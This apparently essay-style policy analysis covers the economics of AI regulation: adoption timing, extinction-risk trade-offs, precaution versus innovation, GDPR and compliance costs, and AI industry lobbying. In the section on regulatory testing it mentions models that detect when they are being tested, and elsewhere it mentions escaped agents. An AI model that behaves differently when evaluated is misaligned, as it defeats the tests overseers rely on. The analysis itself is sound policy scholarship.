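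The most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. One reason is the assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also makes the potential damage grow faster. Another is that faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them.

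In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy, so a sector that ought to wait might go first. A tax set separately for each sector would fix this, but it requires detailed knowledge of the damage in each. Barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough is a cruder policy, but it can still do better than no regulation.

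The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative. The example assumes that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of the sectors involved, and that half of those sectors could not switch back. If the damage were smaller than the technology's output, the result about speed would reverse, and faster growth would call for faster adoption.

The assumption about learning is more doubtful. In the model, people learn at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that people may also learn from early adoption, in which case a government should encourage experiments in a few sectors. If people can't learn about the danger without using the technology, they learn nothing during a general delay, as in the wasted year in the table.

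Their model also concerns the adoption of AI rather than its development. It provides an economic argument for limiting particular uses, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. It applies much less to pacing, or to harm during a developer's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long people should keep using AI if it raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

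Jones infers from Americans' behaviour and policy that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If another year of AI brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of everyone dying, it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so at some point another year of AI is no longer worth the risk.

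When that point comes depends heavily on γ. At γ = 1, people should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher. By then they would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. The annual risk matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from ten times consumption to five. That is below today's value of six, so people should stop at once even at γ = 1. Jones says that both annual figures are "completely made up".

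In a second model, the danger comes all at once, when people adopt the technology. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth adds little, because people who already live comfortably can gain only a limited amount from consuming more. The typical AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 5%, which is almost exactly the limit for γ = 2 with 10% growth, though the survey also counted permanent disempowerment. Two economists who both accept that figure could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about γ, which has nothing to do with AI.

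The last column shows the best argument for accepting danger. Longer lives do not lose their value as extra consumption does, so a technology that saves enough lives can justify a substantial risk of ending them. But halving the death rate in this model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which is a lot to assume. The model also compares using AI with never using it. If a slower path would bring the same cures ten years later, going fast gains only those ten years, and the acceptable risk should be much lower. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the danger.

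Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also prevents every later generation from existing. Anyone who agrees should want lower limits than those in the table.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took the development of AI as given and asked how much protection is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. The main example assumes a 1% chance of extinction in about ten years' time. Spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of that risk, and unlimited spending could remove half. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8%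 of national output every year, even without counting future generations.

That figure is several times what most countries spend on defence, but it depends heavily on uncertain inputs. When Jones drew those inputs at random ten million times, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs, but zero in 33% of them.

The best spending was zero in runs where the danger was small or spending did little to reduce it. These two factors are multiplied together, as in the break-even formula, so cutting either the danger or the share of it that spending can remove to one fifth of its value in the main example would bring the best spending down to zero. Surveys give at least some idea of the danger, but nobody has comparable evidence about how much safety a billion dollars buys, and Jones's central assumption about it is a guess.

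### The costs of the two errors

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, applies similar reasoning to a dispute between two principles. Supporters of AI regulation appeal to the precautionary principle. Since 2013, industry groups in Europe have responded with an "innovation principle". Under its mild form, governments should fully assess how a policy would affect innovation. Under its strong form, new technology would be allowed to go ahead unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

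Kaivanto argues that the strong forms of the innovation principle and the precautionary principle can't be reconciled, because each treats one value as beyond any trade-off. A regulator can follow the weak forms of both by counting the full losses from needless restriction (the innovation principle) and from missed harms (the precautionary principle).

The method comes from signal detection theory, the study of decisions based on unclear evidence, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. The regulator should restrict a product if the evidence is at least K times as likely to appear when the product is harmful as when it is safe. K is A divided by B, where A is the chance that the product is safe times the loss from needlessly restricting it, and B is the chance that it is harmful times the loss from failing to restrict it.

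When K is extremely small, almost any evidence justifies restriction, so waiting for another study is pointless. Kaivanto calls this a red light and identifies it with the weak precautionary principle. When K is extremely large, almost no evidence would justify restriction, and the light is green under the innovation principle. In the amber zone between these extremes, the evidence could support either decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

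The width of the amber zone depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose that needless restriction costs $10 billion and missed harm $300 billion, and that one regulator puts the chance of harm at 5% while another puts it at 2%. The table applies Kaivanto's formula to these invented figures. With weak tests, the scores of harmful and safe products barely differ. With strong tests, they are far apart. (The average scores differ by 0.2 and 2 standard deviations, the lowest and highest values that Kaivanto illustrates.)

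| Regulator's estimate and quality of tests | Safe products restricted | Harmful products restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of harm, weak tests | 99% | 99% |
| 2% chance of harm, weak tests | 1% | 1% |
| 5% chance of harm, strong tests | 22% | 89% |
| 2% chance of harm, strong tests | 11% | 77% |

When tests are weak, two regulators who disagree slightly about the odds adopt opposite policies, with one restricting nearly everything and the other almost nothing. They make fairly similar decisions when the tests are strong. Kaivanto argues that people who don't believe the science act as if the tests were worthless, and then split into those who want to shut AI down and those who want no restrictions.

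This is a good reason to spend money on better tests while the odds are still disputed. It is also a reason to worry about models that can detect when they are being tested, because that ability weakens even strong tests.

For the amber zone, Kaivanto prefers the regulatory sandbox, a trial limited in time and scale. These limits reduce the harm a mistake can do while the regulator and the company learn. Britain's medicines regulator, for example, runs a sandbox for AI medical devices. But Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes do not suit the general-purpose models that cause most of the worry about severe harm. The uses of these models are so open-ended that nobody can list the possible harms, let alone put a value on them.

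Waiting and monitoring is therefore hardest to arrange for the technology that needs it most. Releasing a model to a few trusted partners first, or requiring incident reports, would provide some of the same information. Neither would stop interest groups from fighting over every number in the formula, which Kaivanto also concedes will happen. A company that expects to profit from a model will predictably give a high estimate of the cost of restricting it needlessly.

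### Averages or the worst case

Unlike all these methods, maximin, the worst-case rule, does not use probabilities. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argued that US agencies should apply cost-benefit analysis even to catastrophic risk, and proposed adding this to the White House guidance on how agencies assess rules.

Supporters of maximin reserve it for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities. Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker always relies on a probability, even if only implicitly. A person who takes the subway is assuming that the chance of a terrorist attack is very small. A government that doesn't regulate AI is likewise assuming that the danger is too small to justify a rule.

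This answer is right about the bet, but it proves less than Phillips-Robins wants. A government that rejects the rule in the first example acts as if the chance of disaster were below 1.7%. That doesn't show that it has a reliable estimate, or any estimate more exact than "below 1.7%". The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, makes this point by saying that a political scientist could no doubt give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it.

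The break-even probability is useful here because an official who could never defend a figure of 6% may be able to defend the claim that the chance is above 1.7%. This helps answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that governments should not restrict people based on a guess, but it doesn't fully answer it when the threshold falls in the middle of the range of estimates that informed people defend.

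Unlike maximin, cost-benefit analysis can also compare precautions that reduce a danger without removing it. If three rules might each make an engineered pandemic less likely, even rough estimates of what each one costs and how much it reduces the danger would at least let regulators rank them.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Cost-benefit analysis has its own problem when the loss is large enough, because it can then justify a rule against even a very unlikely danger. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate for the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. At that figure, the break-even probability for a rule that costs $1 billion and removes 20% of the danger falls to about one in 120,000. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, so even they would have to support the rule. Counting the people who might live in future centuries would lower the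 threshold further.

At that point the formula can be used to justify almost any precaution. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of matter that would collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone would have been a reason to ban accelerators. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, because anybody can extract a concession by threatening a large enough disaster.

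The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy. Very high warming is unlikely, but if the probability falls slowly enough at higher temperatures, the expected loss becomes infinite under some standard assumptions. That would imply society should give up nearly all its income to avoid such warming. Economists can prevent this result by capping the loss at the value of human survival, but the amount society should give up then depends heavily on the value they choose.

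Ignoring every chance below some cut-off also has odd results. Phillips-Robins describes a series of choices, each with a slightly lower chance of success than the one before but enough additional lives saved to make up for it. Each step looks like an improvement, yet the last choice offers only a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives. Anyone who rejects that last choice has to say which step was the mistake.

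Phillips-Robins prefers to treat claims with more suspicion the more extravagant they are. An analysis which finds that a policy will save billions of lives probably contains an error, though one which finds that it will save ten may well be right. Agencies should therefore provide a convincing argument in words alongside the numbers, especially when the numbers depend on a small chance of a vast loss.

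In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think a democratic government doesn't need the longtermist argument for doing so, and can't base its policy on it. That argument gives great moral weight to people in the far future and would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Leaving out distant generations keeps the loss from a catastrophe finite and makes the spending easier to defend to the voters who would pay for it.

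Regulating AI can still raise the problem of Pascal's mugging, even though many researchers put the danger at several per cent and not at one in a billion. A rule's benefit is the danger multiplied by the share of it that the rule removes, and that can be tiny even when the danger is not. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% and a new reporting form would remove one part in 50,000 of it. The form would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, which is worth $600 million at Posner's figure. No study could detect an effect that small, or rule out that the form raised the danger by two in a million, perhaps by taking up the time of engineers who would otherwise have found a dangerous fault.

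## What rules have cost and what they have prevented

Nobody has yet measured how much an AI safety law reduces severe harm. California's law on frontier AI took effect only in January 2026, and the disasters it targets are too rare for a count to show whether it works. Economists know more about what rules cost, but mostly from other areas of regulation. A legislator has to rely on evidence from privacy law, labour law and nuclear power, and judge how much of it would apply to a few very large AI companies.

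### Apps and start-ups after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, and it applies to anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, from Google to a student who makes a phone app.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Before the GDPR took effect, about 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter. In the quarter when it took effect, 600,000 disappeared, and by the end of 2018 the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

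The apps that left were mostly little used, with a combined market share of about 3.3%. The apps that never arrived are the bigger loss, because developers can't tell in advance which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues use a model to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the value they get from apps. If one app can replace another much more easily than the model assumes, the loss is about 13%.

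It is also unclear how much of this the GDPR caused, because Janßen and colleagues could not find a group of apps unaffected by the law to use as a comparison. Of the apps made by EU developers, 42.1% left within a year. Between 37.7% and 50% of apps left in each of six distant countries, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues infer that the law reached almost everywhere, but the same pattern would appear if something else had removed the apps.

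Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google itself contributed to the drop in the number of apps in its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and it then removed those that didn't, in the first big clear-out in the store's ten years. Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues link the drop to the GDPR partly because the apps that vanished had seldom been updated and were more likely to ask for sensitive data. Both findings fit a clear-out just as well, because Google was removing outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

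Google's clear-out explains the lack of new apps less well, since Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store. They also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven reported withdrawing an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR probably discouraged many apps, but blaming it for the loss of a third of the store seems to overstate its effect.

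The evidence on investment has a better design. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, studied the money that investors put into young technology companies. In the published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, they compare European ventures with those in the United States and the rest of the world, so a worldwide slump would not show up as an effect of the law. After the 2018 rollout, European ventures got fewer deals and less money than the others. The effect was strongest for newer companies and for those that worked with data or sold to consumers. A press release on PR Newswire put the fall at 26.1% in the monthly number of EU deals and 33.8% in the average amount raised per deal. (Data Catalyst, which supported Wagman's research, promoted the results as a warning about government restrictions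 on data.)

This kind of comparison can exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves $1 million from a start-up in Berlin to one in Boston, the gap between Europe and America widens by $2 million, although Europe has lost only $1 million and total investment hasn't changed. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors in a European venture or to fund one alone.

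Little of this applies to rules that bind only frontier companies, because the GDPR mainly harmed small developers and new ventures. California's law and New York's RAISE Act count a developer as "large" only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law is scoped to small developers. A hobbyist's decision to delete an app rather than hire a lawyer is weak evidence of how OpenAI will respond to a reporting duty.

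The studies would be more relevant to an AI law that covered small companies or delayed the models they build on. If a licensing rule held back a new model for six months, thousands of start-ups might have to wait for it. Some of their products would have failed anyway but, as with the apps, nobody could predict which ones.

### A threshold in French labour law

In France, a company that grows to 50 employees faces much heavier labour regulation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to study how regulation affects invention. Companies with 48 and 52 employees are otherwise much alike, so a sudden change in behaviour around 50 is probably due to the rules.

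They found a sharp fall in the share of innovating firms just below the threshold. Firms of this size also responded with less innovation than others when demand for their products rose for outside reasons. This is probably because a successful invention would make the firm grow, and growing past 50 would bring the extra burden. An earlier version of the study estimated that the regulations lowered innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4%. Most of that came from firms innovating less, and the rest from fewer new firms and more small ones.

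The 5.4% figure is less certain than the dip at the threshold, because the dip is visible in the data, while the 5.4% comes from a model of how all French firms would behave without the regulations.

Frontier AI laws also have thresholds, for revenue and for the computing power used in training. A developer with $480 million in revenue might hesitate to grow, as the French firm does at 48 employees. But thousands of firms pass through the size at which the French rules apply, whereas hardly any AI developer is near $500 million. The leading developers are already far above it, so they can't avoid the rules by inventing a little less. The computing threshold is easier to stay under, since a developer can choose to train a slightly smaller model.

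Aghion and colleagues also found, in the earlier version, that the regulations reduced only incremental innovation. Firms that grew despite the regulatory burden tended to aim for more radical inventions. If AI companies reacted in the same way, rules would prevent some minor improvements but not the big advances. That would reassure people who worry about stagnation more than people who worry about the big advances.

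### What compliance costs

Most official estimates for the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the total cost for all companies that provide such systems at €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. These are upper estimates, and they assume that technical standards defining compliance are available. The Commission expects costs to be 34% higher without those standards, an increase of €68–204 million a year.

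The 34% estimate looks too low. It comes from a survey of companies that had joined a voluntary scheme to prepare for the Act. A fifth of them expected costs to rise by over 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% a rise of 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. If each range is represented by its midpoint, and the top group by 80%, the average is 34% only when the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no rise. Among the companies that gave a figure, the average is about 57%.

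As adopted, the same Act also placed a much milder duty on companies that use AI, which was to make sure their staff understood it well enough. The Commission estimates that this cost each company at most about €1,000 a year. Across some 222,750 companies, the total was up to €223 million a year, more than the lower estimate for the whole high-risk regime, including verification.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act for a single product could cost as much as €400,000 and add up to 17% to development costs. A small company might well abandon a project over that. For frontier models, compliance is a far smaller share of the total because they are so expensive to build. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that the strictest draft rules then being negotiated for general-purpose models would have added about €1 million,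 or 0.22%, to the roughly €457 million invested in GPT-4. The money would have paid for a team of five to run extra tests for about four months, an outside evaluation and the paperwork. The share ranged from 1.34% for the cheapest models in the analysis to 0.07% for a model costing €2 billion.

The Future Society used these estimates to argue for stricter rules, and it describes the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. Even if the real cost were ten times higher, it would add only about 2% to the price of GPT-4.

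American estimates of the compliance burden are mostly in hours. Under President Biden, the Department of Commerce proposed that companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Business groups replied that this was far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, explains why such estimates are unreliable and can be too low or too high. When government auditors reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork, they found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

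Rinehart instead asked three language models to play the part of a compliance officer. They estimated that complying with the Commerce Department's rule would take between 280 and 1,140 hours in the first year. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* applied a similar method to the RAISE Act before New York amended it, and got between 1,070 and 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each year after that. These estimates are guesses, as officials' estimates are, but even the highest is small for these companies. At $148 an hour, which Rinehart gives as the rate for an outside cybersecurity consultant, 2,810 hours would cost about $416,000. That is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue at which the law treats a company as large.

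The total cost of a rule depends heavily on how many companies it covers. Rinehart also reports an official estimate that a set of new privacy rules in California would cost about $3.4 billion in the first year. The rules apply to as many as 52,000 businesses and include risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.

Enforcing a frontier law also costs the public little. Analyzing an earlier version of California's bill, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. Later amendments moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so the final costs will differ. Eight people is not many to check the safety claims of the world's most advanced AI companies, and these laws may be cheap partly because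 they involve little checking.

At these costs, a disclosure rule would have to remove only a tiny share of the danger to break even. But the estimates cover only staff, consultants and fees, not what people lose if a useful product arrives late. For a rule that delays releases, that loss could be much larger.

### Cancers found and crashes avoided

A Swedish trial suggests how much harm a delay can do when a technology works. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI, and Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists, and they raised no more false alarms. In a country where 10,000 screened women a year have breast cancer, screening without the software would miss about 670 cancers a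 year that it could have caught.

The trial doesn't show how many lives this would save. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. This is a better sign that the extra detections matter, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. Waymo has an interest in a favorable result, and the figure depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But the gap is wide enough that the cars would still be safer even if the figure were considerably off.

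Mammogram-reading software and driverless cars have both advanced under safety rules. In Europe, the software is a medical device, and its maker has to show that it meets legal requirements before selling it. California requires permits for driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure, but the cars kept operating on city streets. Regulators could respond to a specific fault in one setting because they were regulating a particular use of AI, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor want AI governed.

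These rules may also have led to deaths by delaying permits. Nobody has measured how many crashes a quicker permit process would have prevented, or how many it would have caused by letting less safe cars onto the road.

Rules on frontier models would probably not have affected the program that the Swedish radiologists used to read mammograms or the software that drives Waymo's cars. Neither is a general-purpose model, and the California and New York laws apply only to models trained with exceptional amounts of computing power. Counting missed tumours or road deaths as harms of those laws is therefore misleading. The benefits lost to a frontier rule would be things that only the most capable general models can do, such as finding a new drug target that specialised software overlooks. These benefits could be larger than anything from mammography, but no trial comparable to the Swedish one,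 which had 106,000 participants, has measured them.

### Ignored warnings and false alarms

If most warnings about new technologies turned out to be false, a legislator would have good reason to wait. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's two-volume *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, from 2001, is mainly about missed harms. For instance, a British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last type of asbestos a century later.

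Critics objected that anyone can make precaution look wise by choosing only the hazards that proved real. The second volume, from 2013, includes a reply by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They looked at 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm, meaning that a government had restricted something harmless. They accepted only four:

- the US government's mass vaccination against a swine flu epidemic in 1976, which never came;
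- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on irradiated food;
- the response to a fungal disease of American maize in the early 1970s.

They argued that in the rest, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the matter, or the government had never acted on the warning.

The 88 cases are a list of complaints about regulation, not a sample of warnings, so they don't show that 95% of warnings are correct. To find that share, someone would have to collect all warnings, including the many that regulators rejected and everybody has since forgotten. The strict definition also keeps the count low. If a government restricts a harmless chemical and scientists are still arguing about it 30 years later, the case counts as unsettled, although people have gone without the chemical all that time.

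Successful precautions are hard to recognise for a related reason. When a government bans a substance and nobody falls ill, the ban may have worked or the substance may have been safe. The four false alarms were unusual because later evidence made it possible to know which was true.

The count does refute the claim that history is full of well-documented panics over nothing. Critics of precaution had good reason to present their best examples, and most of those did not hold up.

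A precaution can also be a mistake when the danger is real, and this may be the more common kind of mistake. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down about half its nuclear capacity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, and estimated that the phase-out cost society roughly €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

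People still dispute whether the phase-out was a mistake. Its defenders can point to nuclear waste, the chance of a serious accident in a crowded country, and the growth of wind and solar power. Some would also blame the deaths on the decision to keep burning coal. Jarvis and colleagues argue that the closures would seem worthwhile only to a government that greatly overestimated the risk or cost of accidents.

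The German case matters for AI because most of the harm came from the substitute. Before restricting a technology, a government should find out what people will use in its place. If a country requires safety reports, its companies will keep using the same models, but if it halts frontier development, they may turn to a foreign model with weaker safeguards, as Germany turned to coal. Germany could have predicted much of the harm, because it had decades of operating records for its reactors and good data on air pollution. Nobody has such records for the AI systems that a halt would prevent.

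### What experts expect AI laws to achieve

With no results to examine, RAND asked 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy what they expected (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026). The specialists answered in three rounds in January and February 2025, under the Delphi method, as in the study by Saeri and colleagues. They judged how well 11 categories of legal and policy measures could make AI developers reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

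The experts were not hopeful about most of the categories. They ranked voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors as the least. By the last round, they had become more sceptical that most of the categories were feasible.

This ranking, which opponents of strict rules could cite, reflects both how desirable and how feasible the experts considered each measure. They thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. A mandatory standard may have ranked low because they thought it would fail to prevent harm, or because they thought Congress would never pass it. The second reason is a forecast about Congress, so legislators shouldn't treat it as a reason to vote no.

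The experts also gave their answers before California passed its law and well before the agent break-ins of 2026. There were only 24 of them, which is a small group even for a careful method.

RAND's experts, who had to judge specific types of law with all their drawbacks, were more pessimistic than the experts whom Saeri and colleagues asked about a loosely defined package of measures. The two studies differ in other ways too, but it would not be surprising if people had more faith in regulation when its details were left vague.

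Better evidence on severe harm will come slowly. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a law halves it. Ten years without a catastrophe would then be about 95% likely with the law and 90% likely without it, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the law had worked. Comparing countries won't help much, because the same few companies sell the same models nearly everywhere. Janßen and colleagues had the same problem with the GDPR. Comparing companies on either side of a threshold won't help much either, because the French study needed thousands of firms and Brookings expects California's law to cover about five to eight.

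Researchers could learn more from events that happen often enough to count. They could check whether companies report escaped agents sooner than they did before the law, how long a known fault goes unfixed, and whether tests before release ever lead a company to change its plans. Air accident investigators similarly study single incidents and near misses in detail, rather than waiting for enough crashes to run a statistical test.

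## How company money has been used against AI rules

Legislators have little direct evidence about what AI rules achieve, so they rely on the people who come to argue about the rules, and AI companies can afford to send a lot of people. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent record amounts on federal lobbying in 2026, and political groups with ties to the industry spent tens of millions of dollars on that year's congressional elections. Some of this money was spent fighting AI rules and some supporting them. The spending is fairly easy to trace, but it is hard to work out what it changed.

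### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often gets its way against a much larger one. Suppose an AI safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 260 million American adults. The public would gain $2.6 billion and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule is well worth having. But each company has $100 million at stake and only four others to coordinate with. The $10 at stake for a voter is hardly enough to justify an afternoon reading the bill, and the voter will get it anyway if other people campaign for the rule.

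George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Industries want things that only governments can give, and politicians need votes and money that industries can help supply. Stigler focused mainly on industries that want regulation, but the same imbalance helps companies that want to avoid it.

The imbalance is worse when the potential harm from AI is severe. A company would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe, so when it weighs a safety rule, it counts all of its compliance costs but only part of the benefit. The people who would gain most are those the rule would save from a disaster, and they cannot know who they are.

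Olson's theory also predicts that people will organise when their own stake is large, and in 2026 they did. A data centre's noise and demand for electricity affect particular towns. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Musicians and publishers, who fear losing income to AI, have trade associations. One such association, the Recording Industry Association of America, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, an amount comparable to the chip-maker Nvidia's spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

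Concern about AI in general is widespread but weak. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an NBC poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance.

### Federal lobbying in 2026

American companies must report each quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table shows spending for the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars.

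| Company | January–March | April–June | First half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 13.1 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 | about 6.5 |
| Microsoft | about 2.3 | 2.69 | about 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 3.53 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.22 |

Most of the quarterly figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The half-year totals, except Meta's, come from the *Financial Times*, and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarises them in Norwegian. Microsoft's first-quarter figure is its half-year total minus its second-quarter figure. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives higher second-quarter figures, $5.3 million for Google's parent company and about $3 million for Microsoft,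 probably because it counts more filings.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's lobbying spending for July to September at $5.9 million. For the same period, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, gives a combined $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, 23% more than in the previous quarter. This implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for them add up to only $4.4 million. The two counts evidently use different methods, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

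OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their lobbying spending quickly from a low base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much in the same quarter of 2026. Meta still spent more in the first half of 2026 than OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft combined.

These totals don't measure spending against AI rules, because a company has to list the subjects it lobbied on but not how much it spent on each or which side it took. Meta's subjects in the second quarter included online child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency. OpenAI and Anthropic work almost entirely on AI, so their totals come closer to measuring AI lobbying, but much of that lobbying concerns their own business. OpenAI lobbied on copyright and cloud computing. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, and on military procurement while it was disputing with the Pentagon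 how the armed forces could use its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, which gave the company another urgent reason to talk to officials.

Bloomberg Government estimated that clients paid outside lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, based on a search of the firms' reports for related words. The estimate is inflated because it counts the whole fee when a client hired a firm for AI and other matters, and because the search terms included "big data" and "robotics". However, it also leaves out spending on companies' own lobbyists. One lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that there is "no such thing as an AI client", since every client now has some interest in AI.

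Lobbying totals also leave out access gained in other ways. Issue One points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council. An adviser who can speak directly to the president's staff may have more influence than a dozen hired lobbyists.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give any to candidates. It can, for example, buy television advertisements attacking a candidate's opponent. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the AI industry's super PACs copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a very large fund, punished candidates who wanted tighter regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties.

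Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman are also among its biggest donors. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so calling their donations OpenAI's money is slightly misleading.

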